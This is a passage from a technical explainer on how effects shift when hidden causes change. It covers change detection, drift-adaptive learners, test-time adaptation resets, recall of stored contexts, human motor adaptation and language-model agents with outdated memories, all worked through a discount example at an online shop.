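| Shortcuts, 2 weeks | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Shortcuts, 4 weeks | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Trending topics, 8 weeks | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Trending topics, 10 weeks | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Huang and colleagues report six such comparisons in their main results. Their method had less bias in all six, but the constant forecast had a smaller squared error in five. Their method follows the trend better on average, but its errors in one week carry over into the next, so its forecasts vary more. In these comparisons, assuming that the effect would last was often more accurate, even though both effects changed.

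A company with many finished experiments can learn from those instead. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Many Hands Make Light Work* with 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. For each new experiment, they predicted the effect on day 55 using earlier experiments whose effects had followed a similar path from day 6 to day 19. The shop could forecast its current shift similarly if it had records of 20 earlier jumps.

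Effects at DoorDash were generally much steadier over time than the outcomes themselves, which is encouraging for anyone who assumes an effect will last. But in about 77% of roughly 1,000 statistical tests, the relationship between early and late effects differed significantly between similar experiments and the rest, so applying a single rate of fading to all experiments would be misleading.

The DoorDash forecasts were more accurate than forecasts that predicted each group's outcome and then took the difference. But Hartog and colleagues did not compare them with simply carrying the early effect forward, which the participants in the industry workshop said is often hard to beat.

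### Which effects get a long test

None of this gives a reliable figure for how often effects last. Sigerson and colleagues write that there is little systematic public evidence, partly because long tests are expensive and companies tend to reserve them for their most important changes. WeChat's two tests were the only long tests of a single change that its search team ran during the study period. Teams also usually stop a test early when the effect is very large, especially when it is obviously harmful, so there are few records of how harmful effects develop.

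Publication also affects which cases we see. The workshop participants thought that public accounts exaggerate how often effects change sign, because such cases make better stories. The examples in *Novelty and Primacy* are likewise a small selection of Microsoft tests in which exposure clearly mattered.

Effects that vanish early can bias the record the other way, because a team has little reason to keep following them. Suppose 100 changes show a benefit in their first week, and 40 have lost it by week 4. The company stops those 40 tests and follows the other 60 for six months, after which 54 still show the benefit. From the long tests alone, the company would estimate that 90% of benefits last, but only 54 of the original 100 did. The shop would make the same mistake if its records included only the earlier jumps that lasted long enough for someone to write them down.

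## What errors follow when the hidden cause disappears or changes?

Suppose the shop has no usable records of earlier jumps and assumes this one will last. From week 12 it offers the discount to nearly everyone, keeping a small group of visitors at full price so that it can measure the effect. The effect stays at 10 for nineteen more weeks, 3 above the break-even point, so by the end of week 30 the shop is ahead by 19 × 3 = 57 sales per 100 visitors. Then the rival restocks and the effect returns to 4. Only the weekly measurement changes in the shop's records.

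### Carrying the old effect over

From week 31, the discount adds 4 sales a week but needs 7 to break even, so each further week loses the equivalent of 3 sales. If the shop took 19 weeks to react, it would lose everything it had gained.

How long a learner takes to adjust depends partly on how much old data its estimate contains. Suppose an effect has been 10 every week and then drops to 4. Ignoring chance error, an average of the last W weeks falls by 6/W each week, so it takes W/2 weeks to reach 7, halfway to the new level. An estimate that keeps half of its old value each week reaches 7 after one week, and one that keeps 90% takes seven weeks.

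A very short memory is riskier than this suggests, because the group paying full price is now small and chance error matters again. Suppose the noise in the weekly measurement has a standard deviation of 6. The last column of the table gives the chance that, in any one week of the shortage, this noise pushes the average below 7 and the shop drops a profitable discount.

| Weeks in the average | Weeks of new data needed to reach 7 | Chance of a false dip below 7 |
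|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 31% |
| 4 | 2 | 16% |
| 16 | 8 | 2% |

Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues point out in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (2013) that recent data are not always the most relevant. Recent data can mislead when measurements are noisy or an old regime comes back.

The harm from slow recovery is hard to measure on real data, because nobody knows for certain when a change happened or how well the learner could have done. Shaker and Hüllermeier, in *Recovery Analysis for Adaptive Learning from Non-Stationary Data Streams*, avoid this problem by combining two real data sets, such as quality ratings of red and of white wine, into a stream that gradually switches from one to the other. They also train the same learner on each data set alone to see how accurate it can be without a change. Recovery starts when accuracy on the mixed stream falls below 95% of the level reached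 on the old data alone, and ends when it reaches 95% of the level for the new data. A second measure is the largest drop in accuracy during that period.

### How long detection takes

Instead of letting its estimate slide, the shop could keep it at 10 and test each week whether the effect has fallen. The classic method is the cumulative-sum test, which *A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (2020) traces to a 1954 paper by Page. Each new measurement x gets a score that compares how probable it would be if the effect were 4 with how probable it would be if the effect were 10. For normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 6, the score simplifies:

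score = ln[p(x if the effect is 4) / p(x if the effect is 10)] = (7 − x)/6

The shop adds up the scores, but never lets the total go below zero:

total this week = max(0, total last week + score)

The detector keeps a running total of scores, which cannot fall below zero, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. While the effect is 10, the score averages −0.5 and the total stays near zero. Once the effect is 4, the score averages +0.5 and the total climbs. Without the floor at zero, a long run of good weeks would build up a large negative total, which later bad weeks would have to cancel before the total could reach the threshold.

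Here is one way the weeks after the restocking could go, with a threshold of 4.6.

| Week | Measured effect | Score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 9 | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| 33 | −2 | 1.50 | 2.17 |
| 34 | 7 | 0.00 | 2.17 |
| 35 | 12 | −0.83 | 1.33 |
| 36 | 4 | 0.50 | 1.83 |
| 37 | −5 | 2.00 | 3.83 |
| 38 | 6 | 0.17 | 4.00 |
| 39 | 3 | 0.67 | 4.67 |

Factories use the same test for quality control. In *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, the engineer measures each deviation in standard deviations and subtracts a constant k before adding it to the total. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that setting k to half the shift gives the shortest delay for a given rate of false alarms. For the shop, this puts the dividing line at 7, which happens to be its break-even point. The total multiplied by 6 is therefore the shop's measured loss since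 the total was last at zero, and the alarm sounds when that loss reaches about 28.

A simple approximation gives the average delay:

delay ≈ ln(average time between false alarms) / information per observation

The information per observation is the average score after the change, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a shift in a normally distributed measurement, it equals the squared shift divided by twice the variance, here 36/72 = 0.5 a week. If the shop accepts one false alarm per 100 weeks, the delay is ln(100)/0.5, or about 9.2 weeks. At 3 a week, the shop loses about 28, half of what the discount earned in nineteen good weeks.

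Itkin (2026) explains the formula intuitively in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*. The limit on false alarms determines how much evidence the test must collect, and each observation supplies a certain amount. Lorden proved in 1971 that no test can have a shorter worst-case delay in the limit as false alarms become very rare.

The formula sets the threshold too high for a shop that tolerates a false alarm every couple of years. A threshold of 4.6 would give about one false alarm in 600 weeks. The statistician David Siegmund worked out a closer approximation, which puts the threshold for one false alarm per 100 weeks at about 2.8 and the delay at about six weeks.

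| Weeks between false alarms | Delay by the simple formula | Loss | Delay by Siegmund's approximation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6 | 14 | 2.4 | 7 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 28 | 6.1 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 13.8 | 41 | 10.5 | 31 |

With either method, making false alarms ten times rarer adds about four weeks of delay. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows the same trade-off for a much smaller shift, of a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, that begins after 500 observations. With a threshold of 2, the test detects the shift 60 observations after it begins. Lowering the threshold to 1 would make the test react sooner, but it also causes a false alarm at observation 112.

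Suppose each false alarm makes the shop drop the discount for four weeks, which costs it 12. If a shortage lasts D weeks and false alarms come every γ weeks on average, they are expected to cost 12D/γ. The expected loss from late detection is 6 ln γ by the simple formula. The sum is smallest when γ = 2D, so the shop should accept one false alarm per 100 weeks in a 50-week shortage and one per 20 weeks in a 10-week shortage. The shop would therefore have to know roughly how long the shortage will last to choose the best threshold.

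Unlike many learners, the shop knows both the level it is leaving and the level it is likely to return to. Xie and colleagues describe tests for cases where the new level is unknown, which try every possible level or average over them. A partial return also takes longer to detect. If the rival restocked only some of its range and the effect fell to 6, a shop using a threshold of 4.6 would need roughly 20 weeks to notice, though it would lose only 1 a week until then.

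Real detectors can be much slower than the formula suggests. Itkin tested detectors that watch a language model's output for the point where it starts making things up. For one false alarm per 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the formula gives a delay of 1.3 tokens. The best detectors caught fewer than a third of the changes and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch those. Most of the gap in delay arose because the detector's score captured less than a quarter of the information in its inputs.

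### Averages that describe neither regime

If the shop's window covers the same number of weeks before and after the restocking, its average is 7 added sales a week, although the discount never added 7 in any week. The discount was clearly worth offering during the shortage and clearly not worth offering afterwards, but the average makes it seem not to matter whether the shop offers it.

An average of 7 can still be the right forecast when the shop cannot guess a week's regime, but using it is a mistake when the shop could infer the regime from its data. Suppose shortages fill half of all weeks. Always offering the discount earns nothing on average, because gains of 3 during shortages cancel losses of 3 in other weeks, and never offering it earns nothing either. Offering it only during shortages would earn an average of 1.5 a week.

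Learners that never discard data blend the old and new regimes for the longest time. Gama and colleagues note that many online methods have no explicit way to forget, so they adapt only as new data dilute the old. Decay and fixed windows shorten the blending, but every fixed window still contains data from both regimes for a while after the change.

Drift detectors try to discard data from before a change. One of the best known is ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Bifet and Gavaldà introduced in 2007. It keeps a window of recent values and checks whether the window can be split into an older and a newer part whose averages differ by more than chance would explain. If so, it drops old data. The window therefore grows in stable periods, which reduces noise, and shrinks after a change.

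ADWIN needs enough data on both sides of the split, however. With noise of 6 a week, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

6 × √(1/old weeks + 1/new weeks)

Suppose the shop cuts the window when the difference exceeds two standard errors. (ADWIN's own rule is stricter because it checks many possible splits.) With 20 weeks of the shortage in the window, a drop of 6 typically reaches that limit after five weeks at the new level. With only five weeks of the shortage in the window, it typically takes 20 weeks. If the limit is three standard errors, the same drop typically takes 17 weeks to reach it with 20 shortage weeks in the window, and never reaches it with five. Short regimes are therefore the hardest to separate. The cumulative-sum test avoids this problem if the shop already knows both levels.

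A false alarm makes a detector throw away good data. In their survey, Gama and colleagues describe a system that estimates the flow of fuel into an industrial boiler that workers feed by hand. The flow changes abruptly when feeding starts or stops, but the sensors also produce outliers that look like changes. Standard detectors such as ADWIN gave reasonable results, and Gama and colleagues suggest adapting them to the application.

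Even if the shop discards its old data at exactly the right time, it still assumes that the new level will last. It also loses what it had learned about the shortage, which it may need again.

### Crediting the wrong cause

Suppose the shop introduced a new checkout page in week 11, the same week that the rival ran out of stock. The effect was 4 in every week with the old page and 10 in every week from 11 to 30. A model that includes the page as an input will attribute all 6 extra sales to it, leaving no unexplained shift, so the shop sees no reason to worry. The data from those 30 weeks can't separate the page's effect from the shortage's, because both began together.

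The forecasts are accurate as long as the shortage lasts. When it ends, the effect falls to 4 with the new page still in place, and the model has to revise the credit it gave. If it compares the average effect with and without the new page, the estimated contribution of the page after n weeks is

6 × 20/(20 + n)

That is still 3 after 20 weeks and 1 after 100. Meanwhile the shop may have paid to build the same page for its other sites.

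A short window corrects the forecast faster, but it doesn't correct how much the model credits to the new page. Once every week in the window has the new page, there are no old-page weeks to compare with, so the data in the window can't be used to estimate what the page does. Carrying the latest error forward causes a different problem. The model still credits the page with 6, so the shop records an unexplained shift of −6 and correctly forecasts 4 + 6 − 6 = 4. But if the shop then goes back to the old page, it will forecast 4 − 6 = −2, when the true effect is 4.

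Drift detectors that monitor forecast errors offer little help. The forecasts are good between weeks 12 and 30, so there is nothing to detect. An alarm around week 40 would correctly point to a change in about week 31, but nobody would have a reason to connect that change with the page. If the shop had shown the new page to a random half of its visitors, it would have found the discount's effect to be 10 with either page and would have correctly left the shift unexplained.

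### Corrections that outlive their cause

The heated room became too warm after someone closed the window, because the extra heat that had cancelled one disturbance had become another.

The shop can make the same mistake with prices. Suppose it normally sells 20 orders per 100 visitors at full price, which is also the most it can pack. The shortage brings 6 more orders, so the shop raises its prices until sales are back at 20. When the rival restocks, the higher prices reduce sales to 14. If the shop had left its prices alone, sales would have returned to 20. A correction that fully cancels a disturbance of 6 creates an error of −6 when the disturbance ends.

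Late data make this worse. Suppose the rival alternates between three weeks out of stock and three weeks in stock, and the shop's figures arrive three weeks late. Each correction then arrives just as the situation reverses, so sales are 26 during every shortage and 14 in between. They miss the target by 6 every week, whereas without any correction they would miss it only half the time. A six-week average would do better than either, even though it blends the two regimes and obscures lasting changes. It would always correct for 3 extra orders, giving sales of 23 during shortages and 17 in between.

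Hiring is harder to undo than a price change. When online shopping surged during the pandemic, Shopify, which sells software for online shops, expanded on the bet that online shopping's share of retail had permanently jumped ahead by five or even ten years. By mid-2022 the share was back to roughly its pre-pandemic trend. That July, chief executive Tobi Lütke told staff that he had got this wrong and that the company would cut about 10% of its workforce.

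Shopify assumed that a change in shopping would persist, although the cause wasn't hidden. Everyone knew that the pandemic had changed how people shopped, but nobody knew how much of the change would outlast it. A company that identifies a cause correctly still has to estimate how long the effect will last.

### Models that update themselves without labels

The shop measures the effect every week, so it eventually sees its mistakes. A model in continual test-time adaptation has no such check. An image classifier trained on clear photographs has to work in fog, in the dark or through a dirty lens, and it keeps adjusting itself to the incoming images without the correct answers, called labels. A well-known method called Tent adjusts the model to make it more confident in its predictions. When a prediction is wrong, the model becomes more confident in the mistake, and it keeps the altered settings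 when conditions change.

These tests are relevant because the model keeps its adjustments after the conditions that prompted them have gone, but they do not involve an effect shift as defined here. The relation between image and label stays the same, since a cat in fog is still a cat.

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, tested such methods on streams of 7.5 million images, ten times longer than the usual benchmark. One kind of image damage gradually gave way to another while the difficulty stayed constant. All but one of the published methods eventually did worse than the same model without adaptation. The researchers then tried returning the model to its original settings after every 1,000 batches of 64 images. At medium difficulty, the model was right 17.3% of the time without adaptation and 1.1% with a method called ETA. Adding resets to essentially the same method raised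 this to 38.9%, compared with 35.4% for EATA, the best earlier method.

A reset ends every adjustment after a fixed time, whether it was right or wrong. It helps so much here because the errors compound. The shop's estimate does not have this problem, because each new measurement pulls it towards the true value. These results are therefore not a reason for the shop to return to 4 on a fixed schedule.

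The same conditions often return, as when a surveillance camera runs through day and night. Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, ran models through the same sequence of damaged images 20 times. Their method, PeTTA, measures how far the model's internal representation of each class has moved from the original. As that distance grows, PeTTA pulls the model back more strongly and lets it change more slowly. The error rates on a set of small images with ten classes were as follows.

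| Method | 1st visit | 10th visit | 20th visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.5% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| RoTTA, an earlier method | 24.6% | 54.1% | 70.3% |
| RDumb | 31.1% | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| PeTTA | 24.3% | 22.8% | 23.0% |

After a single pass, RoTTA looked almost as good as PeTTA, but by the end it was labelling nearly every animal as a deer and most vehicles as aeroplanes.

Later studies disagree about PeTTA. The table compares accuracy on the slowly changing benchmark that Press and colleagues built, at a difficulty where the unadapted model scores about 17%. Two of the studies are from 2026: *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, by Lim, Hwang and Lee, and *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, by Sójka, Masana and colleagues.

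| Study | RDumb | PeTTA |
|---|---|---|
| Hoang and colleagues | 25% | 36% |
| Lim and colleagues | 39% | 23% |
| Sójka and colleagues | 37% | 13% |

The timing of the resets may be part of the reason. Hoang and colleagues describe resetting after every 1,000 images, while Press and colleagues reset after every 1,000 batches, or 64,000 images. A model that resets every 1,000 images has little time to adapt. This could explain RDumb's low score in the first row, but not why PeTTA did so much worse in the other two.

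Sójka and colleagues examined a common safeguard in which the model learns from a "teacher", a slowly changing copy of itself. Like the shop's decaying estimate, the teacher keeps a share β of its old settings at each update. With the usual β of 0.999, the original settings have a weight of 37% after 1,000 updates and less than 1% after 5,000, so the teacher gradually absorbs the model's errors. In one test, accuracy was 27.3% over a single pass through the images but 7.9% over 20 passes, below the unadapted model's 18.0%. A slower teacher, with β at 0.9999, did well over 20 passes in another test but had fallen well behind a frozen teacher by the hundredth.

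Freezing the teacher at its original settings raised accuracy over 20 passes in the first test from 7.9% to 31.3%. In 40 long tests of four published methods, accuracy was clearly below the unadapted model's in 21 with the moving teacher and in only a handful with the frozen one. But a frozen teacher also holds back useful adaptation. It cut the accuracy of one method, CoTTA, from 52.8% to 35.4% on a long test where the moving teacher had worked well. With batches of 64 images, RDumb still had the best average of all the methods compared, at 53.3%.

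Lim and colleagues' method resets the model when its predictions become concentrated on fewer classes than usual, rather than on a fixed schedule. It mainly resets the layers nearest the output, where harm from wrong labels tends to start. They tested it on a difficult stream in which each kind of damage lasted for 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 batches, chosen at random. Adding resets every 1,000 batches to an existing method, ROID, lowered its accuracy from 16.5% to 16.0%, while adding their adaptive resets raised it to 21.6%. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reran several methods on identical data and found that ROID with these adaptive resets was the strongest of the earlier reset methods.

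False alarms did little harm in this setting. When Lim and colleagues made their test more sensitive, it triggered more resets in models that were adapting correctly, yet accuracy improved. An unnecessary reset erases some recent learning, which the model can regain from the next images, whereas a model that has collapsed may never recover. For the shop, a false alarm means weeks without a profitable discount, so the shop has reason to set a stricter threshold.

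## Does it help to remember earlier contexts?

Suppose the rival, which restocked in week 31, sells out again in week 50. If the shop had stored one estimate for each regime, 4 for normal weeks and 10 for shortages, it would only have to work out which regime it is in, rather than relearn the effect of a shortage. This approach replaces the assumption that the latest shift will last with the assumption that old regimes come back much as they were.

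### Storing old rules

In 1996 Widmer and Kubat described a program, FLORA3, that works this way. It learns a rule for classifying objects from a window of recent examples, and saves a copy whenever the rule becomes stable. If its accuracy drops or the rule suddenly becomes complicated, the program shrinks the window and looks for a saved rule that fits the remaining examples. It then adjusts the saved rule to those examples, removes any parts they don't support, and adopts the result only if it is simpler than the current rule. Adjusting the saved rule allows for contexts that return in a slightly different form, as fashions do.

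Widmer and Kubat tested FLORA3 on objects that varied in size, colour and shape. The rule changed every 40 examples, cycling three times through three rules such as "small and red" and "green or circular". From the second cycle on, FLORA3 nearly always recovered faster than the same program without a memory. But it did worse when the third rule first appeared, because it sometimes wrongly brought back an old one. It also usually stored between four and seven rules, although there were only three. Noise and slow drift made it even less stable, so a successor, FLORA4, kept rules that were usually right instead of requiring them to fit every example.

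Harries, Sammut and Horn (1998), in *Extracting Hidden Context*, looked for contexts in data already collected. They point out that methods that learn from a whole data set at once assume that it is all of one kind. Their method instead clusters the data into stable contexts, each with its own rule, and they used it successfully on a flight simulator control task. In the shop's records up to week 49, such clustering should put weeks 11 to 30 in one group and the rest in another. The estimate for normal weeks could then use 29 weeks of data from two separate stretches. But the shop would still have to work out which group week 50 belongs to.

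### Working out which context is active

A learner rarely knows for certain that the context has changed, and if it has, whether the context is new or familiar. *Structuring the World*, a review of how people learn, describes theories that treat this as a problem of Bayesian inference. After each measurement y, the probability of context j is

P(j | y) = P(j) · P(y | j) / Σ_i P(i) · P(y | i)

Here P(j) is the probability of context j just before the measurement. It depends on last week's probabilities and on how often each context changes to another.

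Suppose each of the shop's two regimes has a one-in-ten chance of ending in any week, and the noise in its weekly test has a standard deviation of 2. The shop is sure that week 49 was normal, so before it runs the test in week 50, the probability of a shortage is 0.1. It then measures an effect of 9. If the noise is normally distributed, that result is e³, or about 20, times as probable if the true effect is 10 as if it is 4. The odds of a shortage rise from 1/9 to about 20/9, a probability of 0.69.

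A shortage could end or begin before week 51, so the probability of a shortage that week is 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.1 = 0.65. The forecast is then 4 + 6 × 0.65 = 7.9, which is high enough to justify the discount. An estimate that keeps half of its old value each week would have reached only 6.5.

The shop should also allow for a context it has never seen. Suppose it gives such a context a probability of 1%, subtracted from the probability of the normal context, and considers every effect between −20 and 30 equally likely in the new context. The table shows how the shop's conclusion depends on what it measures in week 50.

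| Measured effect | Normal | Shortage | New context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 9 | 30% | 69% | 1% |
| 18 | 0% | 3% | 97% |

A new context could produce a wide range of effects, so it gives each one little probability, and the learner chooses a stored context whenever one fits reasonably well. That choice is usually right, but if a new cause happened to raise the effect to 9, the shop would mistake the new cause for a shortage, much as FLORA3 brought back the wrong rule.

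The next shortage may also differ from the last. If its true effect is 8, a shop that keeps using 10 will forecast too much. It can avoid this by treating the stored 10 as uncertain. If that uncertainty has a standard deviation of 2, the same as the noise, the shop's estimate for shortages falls to 9 after one measurement of 8 and to 8.4 after four.

Some methods don't identify contexts. In *Retrieval-Augmented Online Learning for Concept Drift Adaptation* (Du, 2025), a small neural network retrained at each step on stored examples whose inputs resembled the current one. In the simplest version, this raised final accuracy from 83.3% to 84.5% on electricity prices and from 68.6% to 73.9% on electricity use. On noisy flight-delay data, accuracy fell from 71.2% to 71.0%. Matching inputs can identify a hidden context only if the context shows up in the inputs. The rival's shortage doesn't show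 up in the shop's records, so a search for similar visitors would return people from both during the shortage and outside it.

### When recall beats relearning

The value of a stored context depends on how long relearning it would take. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Recall or Relearn?* using TabPFN, a pretrained transformer that predicts from a table of labelled examples. It adapts when the examples change, without retraining. The data came in batches of 100, and the labels for each batch arrived one batch late.

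A learner trained on a window of the latest 1,000 examples was 17% to 51% accurate in the first five batches after an old regime returned. A learner given the right stored examples was at least 99% accurate. Most of that gap came from keeping examples from before the change. A learner that emptied its window whenever a drift detector raised an alarm was 81% to 88% accurate, because about 200 new examples were enough to learn these regimes again.

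Wu and colleagues prove a formula for the gain from recall. Let a(n) be the accuracy with n examples from the current regime, J the number of batches the regime lasts, B the batch size and s the number of stored examples. As long as the window has room for all the new examples, the average gain in accuracy over relearning is

(1/J) · Σ_{j=1}^{J−1} max(0, a(s) − a(jB)) + first-batch term

Suppose the stored examples give 95% accuracy, while fresh ones give 75% after one batch, then 85%, 90% and 95%. If the regime lasts five batches, the sum contributes (20 + 10 + 5 + 0)/5 = 7 percentage points. If it lasts 20 batches, the same total is divided by 20 and contributes only 1.75 points. The first-batch term covers the predictions made before any labels from the returning regime arrive. It can be as large as 1/J in either direction, which is 20 points for the five-batch regime and could outweigh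 the later gain from recall.

By this reasoning, remembering earlier contexts helps little if a shop needs only one number and can relearn it in a few weeks. It should help more if a retailer estimates separate effects for thousands of products, because there is far more to relearn.

The formula assumes that each stored set comes from one regime and that the better set has a clear advantage on every labelled batch. To test whether the formula was useful without those guarantees, Wu and colleagues measured how quickly TabPFN learned different artificial regimes and used this to predict where memory would help. The easiest regime took 50 examples to learn and the hardest took more than 1,000. On fresh data, the predicted and actual gains had a rank correlation of 0.83. Compared with emptying the window, memory added up to 8.5 points in the hardest case, but only 0.1 points on standard test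 streams that were easy to relearn.

Storing the right examples is hard when nobody marks where a regime begins. When the researchers cut the data into segments of 500 examples that lined up with the regimes, memory did 3.1 points better than emptying the window. When they moved the changes 200 examples into the segments, so that segments mixed regimes, memory did 3.7 points worse. Realigning the segments restored almost all of the gain.

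Their full method, MICE, therefore starts a new segment when the error rate jumps. It merges a finished segment with a stored set if predicting the segment from that set gives an error rate at most 2 percentage points higher than predicting it from the segment's own data. To predict, MICE weights each stored set and each of several recent windows in proportion to exp(−10 × loss), where the loss is its average log-loss on the latest labelled batch. This resembles the Bayesian rule, but the weights depend only on that batch, so MICE can switch quickly.

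MICE did better than emptying the window on 70 of 72 artificial streams with regimes starting at random points, by an average of 2.9 points. The gain was only about 0.7 points with fixed segments. MICE detected 570 of the 576 changes in the batch where they occurred or the next one. On a second set of 72 streams, it did better than emptying the window on all of them.

Because recall can go wrong, MICE also mixes its prediction with one based on the latest 1,000 examples, giving more weight to whichever has recently done better. The loss is half the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcome, and a batch's loss counts 10% less with each batch that follows. Wu and colleagues prove that, for any data, MICE's total loss exceeds that of the 1,000-example prediction by at most 2 ln 2, or about 1.39.

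These weights add up to at most 10, so the guarantee allows an extra loss of about 0.14 per batch. The window's average loss on real data was 0.116, so MICE's loss could be more than twice the window's without breaking the guarantee. But in practice, the largest total excess across 33 development streams was only 0.15.

The table shows average accuracy on 24 artificial streams and 29 real ones, which include electricity prices, insect sensors and flight delays.

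| Method | Artificial streams | Real streams |
|---|---|---|
| Latest 1,000 examples | 61.9% | 83.3% |
| Emptying the window at detected changes | 84.1% | 81.5% |
| MICE | 86.4% | 83.8% |

On real data, emptying the window did more harm than good. MICE beat the plain window on 24 of the 29 streams and never trailed it by more than 0.23 points. Its largest gain, 4.7 points, came on a stream with a daily cycle. In a version with fixed segments, the stored sets themselves added only 0.35 points on average.

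A plain window of 3,000 examples was more accurate than that version on 21 of the 29 real streams and used about 2.5 times less compute. MICE was still 0.31 points more accurate on average, because it did much better on a few streams with sharp changes. For many real streams, keeping more of the recent data works as well as remembering old regimes.

### How people remember forces

People face a similar problem whenever they pick up a carton without knowing whether it is full. Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert (2021), in *Contextual inference underlies the learning of sensorimotor repertoires*, propose that the brain keeps separate memories for different contexts. In their model, COIN, the brain's inference about the context controls when it creates, updates and uses each memory. Someone's movements can therefore change because the brain has updated a memory or because it has switched to a different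 one.

In a typical experiment, people reach for a target while holding a robotic arm that pushes their hand sideways. They learn to push back until their movements are straight. The arm then pushes the other way for a while, and the first adaptation seems to disappear. Finally, the arm holds the hand on a straight path, so they can't make visible errors. They still start to push as they did against the first force, an effect called spontaneous recovery. People also relearn a force faster the second time, which is called savings.

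COIN attributes both effects to changes in people's beliefs about the context. The memory of the first force survives the reversal, but people stop using it because they no longer think that force is present. Once the errors vanish, they have little evidence about the force, so the context they have met most often seems likely again. Savings occur because, when the first force returns, people only have to believe again that it is present.

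Smith, Ghazizadeh and Shadmehr (2006), in *Interacting Adaptive Processes with Different Timescales Underlie Short-Term Motor Learning*, had already explained spontaneous recovery without any contexts. In their model, a person's adaptation is the sum of a fast process, which responds strongly to errors but decays quickly, and a slow process, which responds weakly but decays slowly. The old adaptation returns when the fast process fades and stops cancelling the slow one. For example, if the slow process is at +4 and the fast one at −4 after the reversal, they sum to zero and the adaptation seems to have gone. If the fast process then loses half its value on each reach and the slow one loses 1%, the sum rises to 2.0 after one reach, 3.4 after three and 3.7 after five.

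Spontaneous recovery therefore can't show that people store contexts. *Reduction in Learning Rates Associated with Anterograde Interference* notes that two such processes can also predict savings and how much people retain after 24 hours. *Modeling human visuomotor adaptation with a disturbance observer framework* (Sharma, ’t Hart and colleagues, 2026) offers another account, closer to the disturbance models used in control engineering. It combines a quick response to errors, an estimate of the lasting disturbance and a slower system that learns from that estimate.

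Other experiments are harder for the fast-and-slow model to explain. With suitable cues, people can learn two opposite forces at the same time, but in the simple model, learning one means unlearning the other. In *Timescales of motor memory formation in dual-adaptation*, Forano and Franklin (2020) considered an extended model with one fast process and several slow ones. This model can explain how people learn both forces, but it doesn't predict the spontaneous recovery that the experiments found during such learning. Heald and colleagues also predicted and confirmed what they call evoked recovery, in which a brief return of the first force brings its memory back.

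Reliable cues make switching much easier. In *The effects of probabilistic context inference on motor adaptation*, Cuevas Rivera and Kiebel (2023) simulated a simplified version of COIN. With a reliable cue, the simulated people switched almost at once when the force disappeared. Without one, they switched more slowly, and when their sense of their own movement was also noisy, some missed the change entirely.

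Even an arbitrary signal can become a cue. In *Contextual effects in sensorimotor adaptation adhere to associative learning rules* (2022), Avraham, Taylor and colleagues played a tone or showed a light just before each reach, and paired only one of the two with an error. After 600 reaches, the signal alone changed the direction of movement by about 1 degree, compared with a total adaptation of about 15 degrees. The shop would do better to look for a direct cue, such as an out-of-stock notice on the rival's website. It could learn more from that than from several weeks of noisy sales figures.

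### When the memory is out of date

A situation can look the same as before but work differently. This is a problem for language-model agents, programs that use a model such as GPT-4o to carry out tasks in many steps, because they often store records of what they did and what happened, and consult them later. In *GLOVE*, Yin and Du (2026) let agents build up these records in one version of a task and then changed the task.

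On a web-shopping task, an agent with a simple memory succeeded in 85% of attempts before the change and in none afterwards. Without a memory, the agent succeeded in 15% before and 5% afterwards. In that test, the agent could observe that its actions had different results after the change. Yin and Du also made hidden changes, which altered the rewards or rules but not how the situation looked. The table shows the agents' scores.

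| Task | Memory | Before the hidden change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web shopping | None | 82.5 | 87.5 |
| Web shopping | Simple | 100 | 75 |
| Crossing a frozen lake | None | 0 | 0 |
| Crossing a frozen lake | Simple | 47.5 | 50 |

In web shopping, memory raised performance by 17.5 points before the change and lowered it by 12.5 points afterwards. In a random mixture of old and changed tasks, memory would help on average if at least 42% of the tasks followed the old rules. On the frozen lake, where the agent has to avoid holes in the ice, even outdated memory was better than none.

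GLOVE, Yin and Du's proposed remedy, compares each result with the stored results of the same action in the same situation. If new results repeatedly differ from the stored ones, it tries the action again several times and replaces the old records with the new results. This brought the success rate in web shopping back to 85% after the first visible change and 95% after a second. After the hidden change, it raised the score from 75 to 93.8.

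Overwriting a record with the latest result is not enough, because an agent may then avoid the action that would correct the record. In one test on the frozen lake, moving down led into a hole after the first change but was safe again after the second. An agent that kept only the latest result never moved down in 381 moves after the second change, so it never discovered this and failed all 20 attempts. An agent using GLOVE, which deliberately re-tests suspect records, succeeded in 15 of 20. Even when the other methods could spend the same total number of moves on the task itself, GLOVE had 31 successes and the best of the others had 18.

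Re-testing is cheap when an action always has the same result, since one attempt is enough. When results vary by chance, Yin and Du prove that the number of attempts needed is at most

2(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

where K is the number of possible outcomes, δ the accepted chance of failure and ε the accepted total error in the outcome probabilities. With two outcomes, a 5% chance of failure and each probability within 0.1 of its true value (ε = 0.2), that is about 220 attempts. If the agent can't safely repeat an action, GLOVE hides the suspect record and waits for the situation to come up again. In one test this delayed recovery from episode 26 to episode 32 after the first change, and from 45 to 54 after the second.

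GLOVE also deletes the records it finds to be wrong. If the old rules come back, the agent has to learn them again, just as the shop would if it overwrote its estimate for shortages. Keeping the old records under a separate context would avoid this, but then the agent might recall records from the wrong context.

In *Scaling to Adapt*, Yan, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured the harm caused by that mistake. They trained a model to predict what a grid world would look like after each move. Hidden rules changed what the commands did, for example by rotating the direction of movement. The model received records of 256 earlier moves, from which it could infer the current rule without retraining. The researchers then varied the records while keeping the model and the tasks the same.

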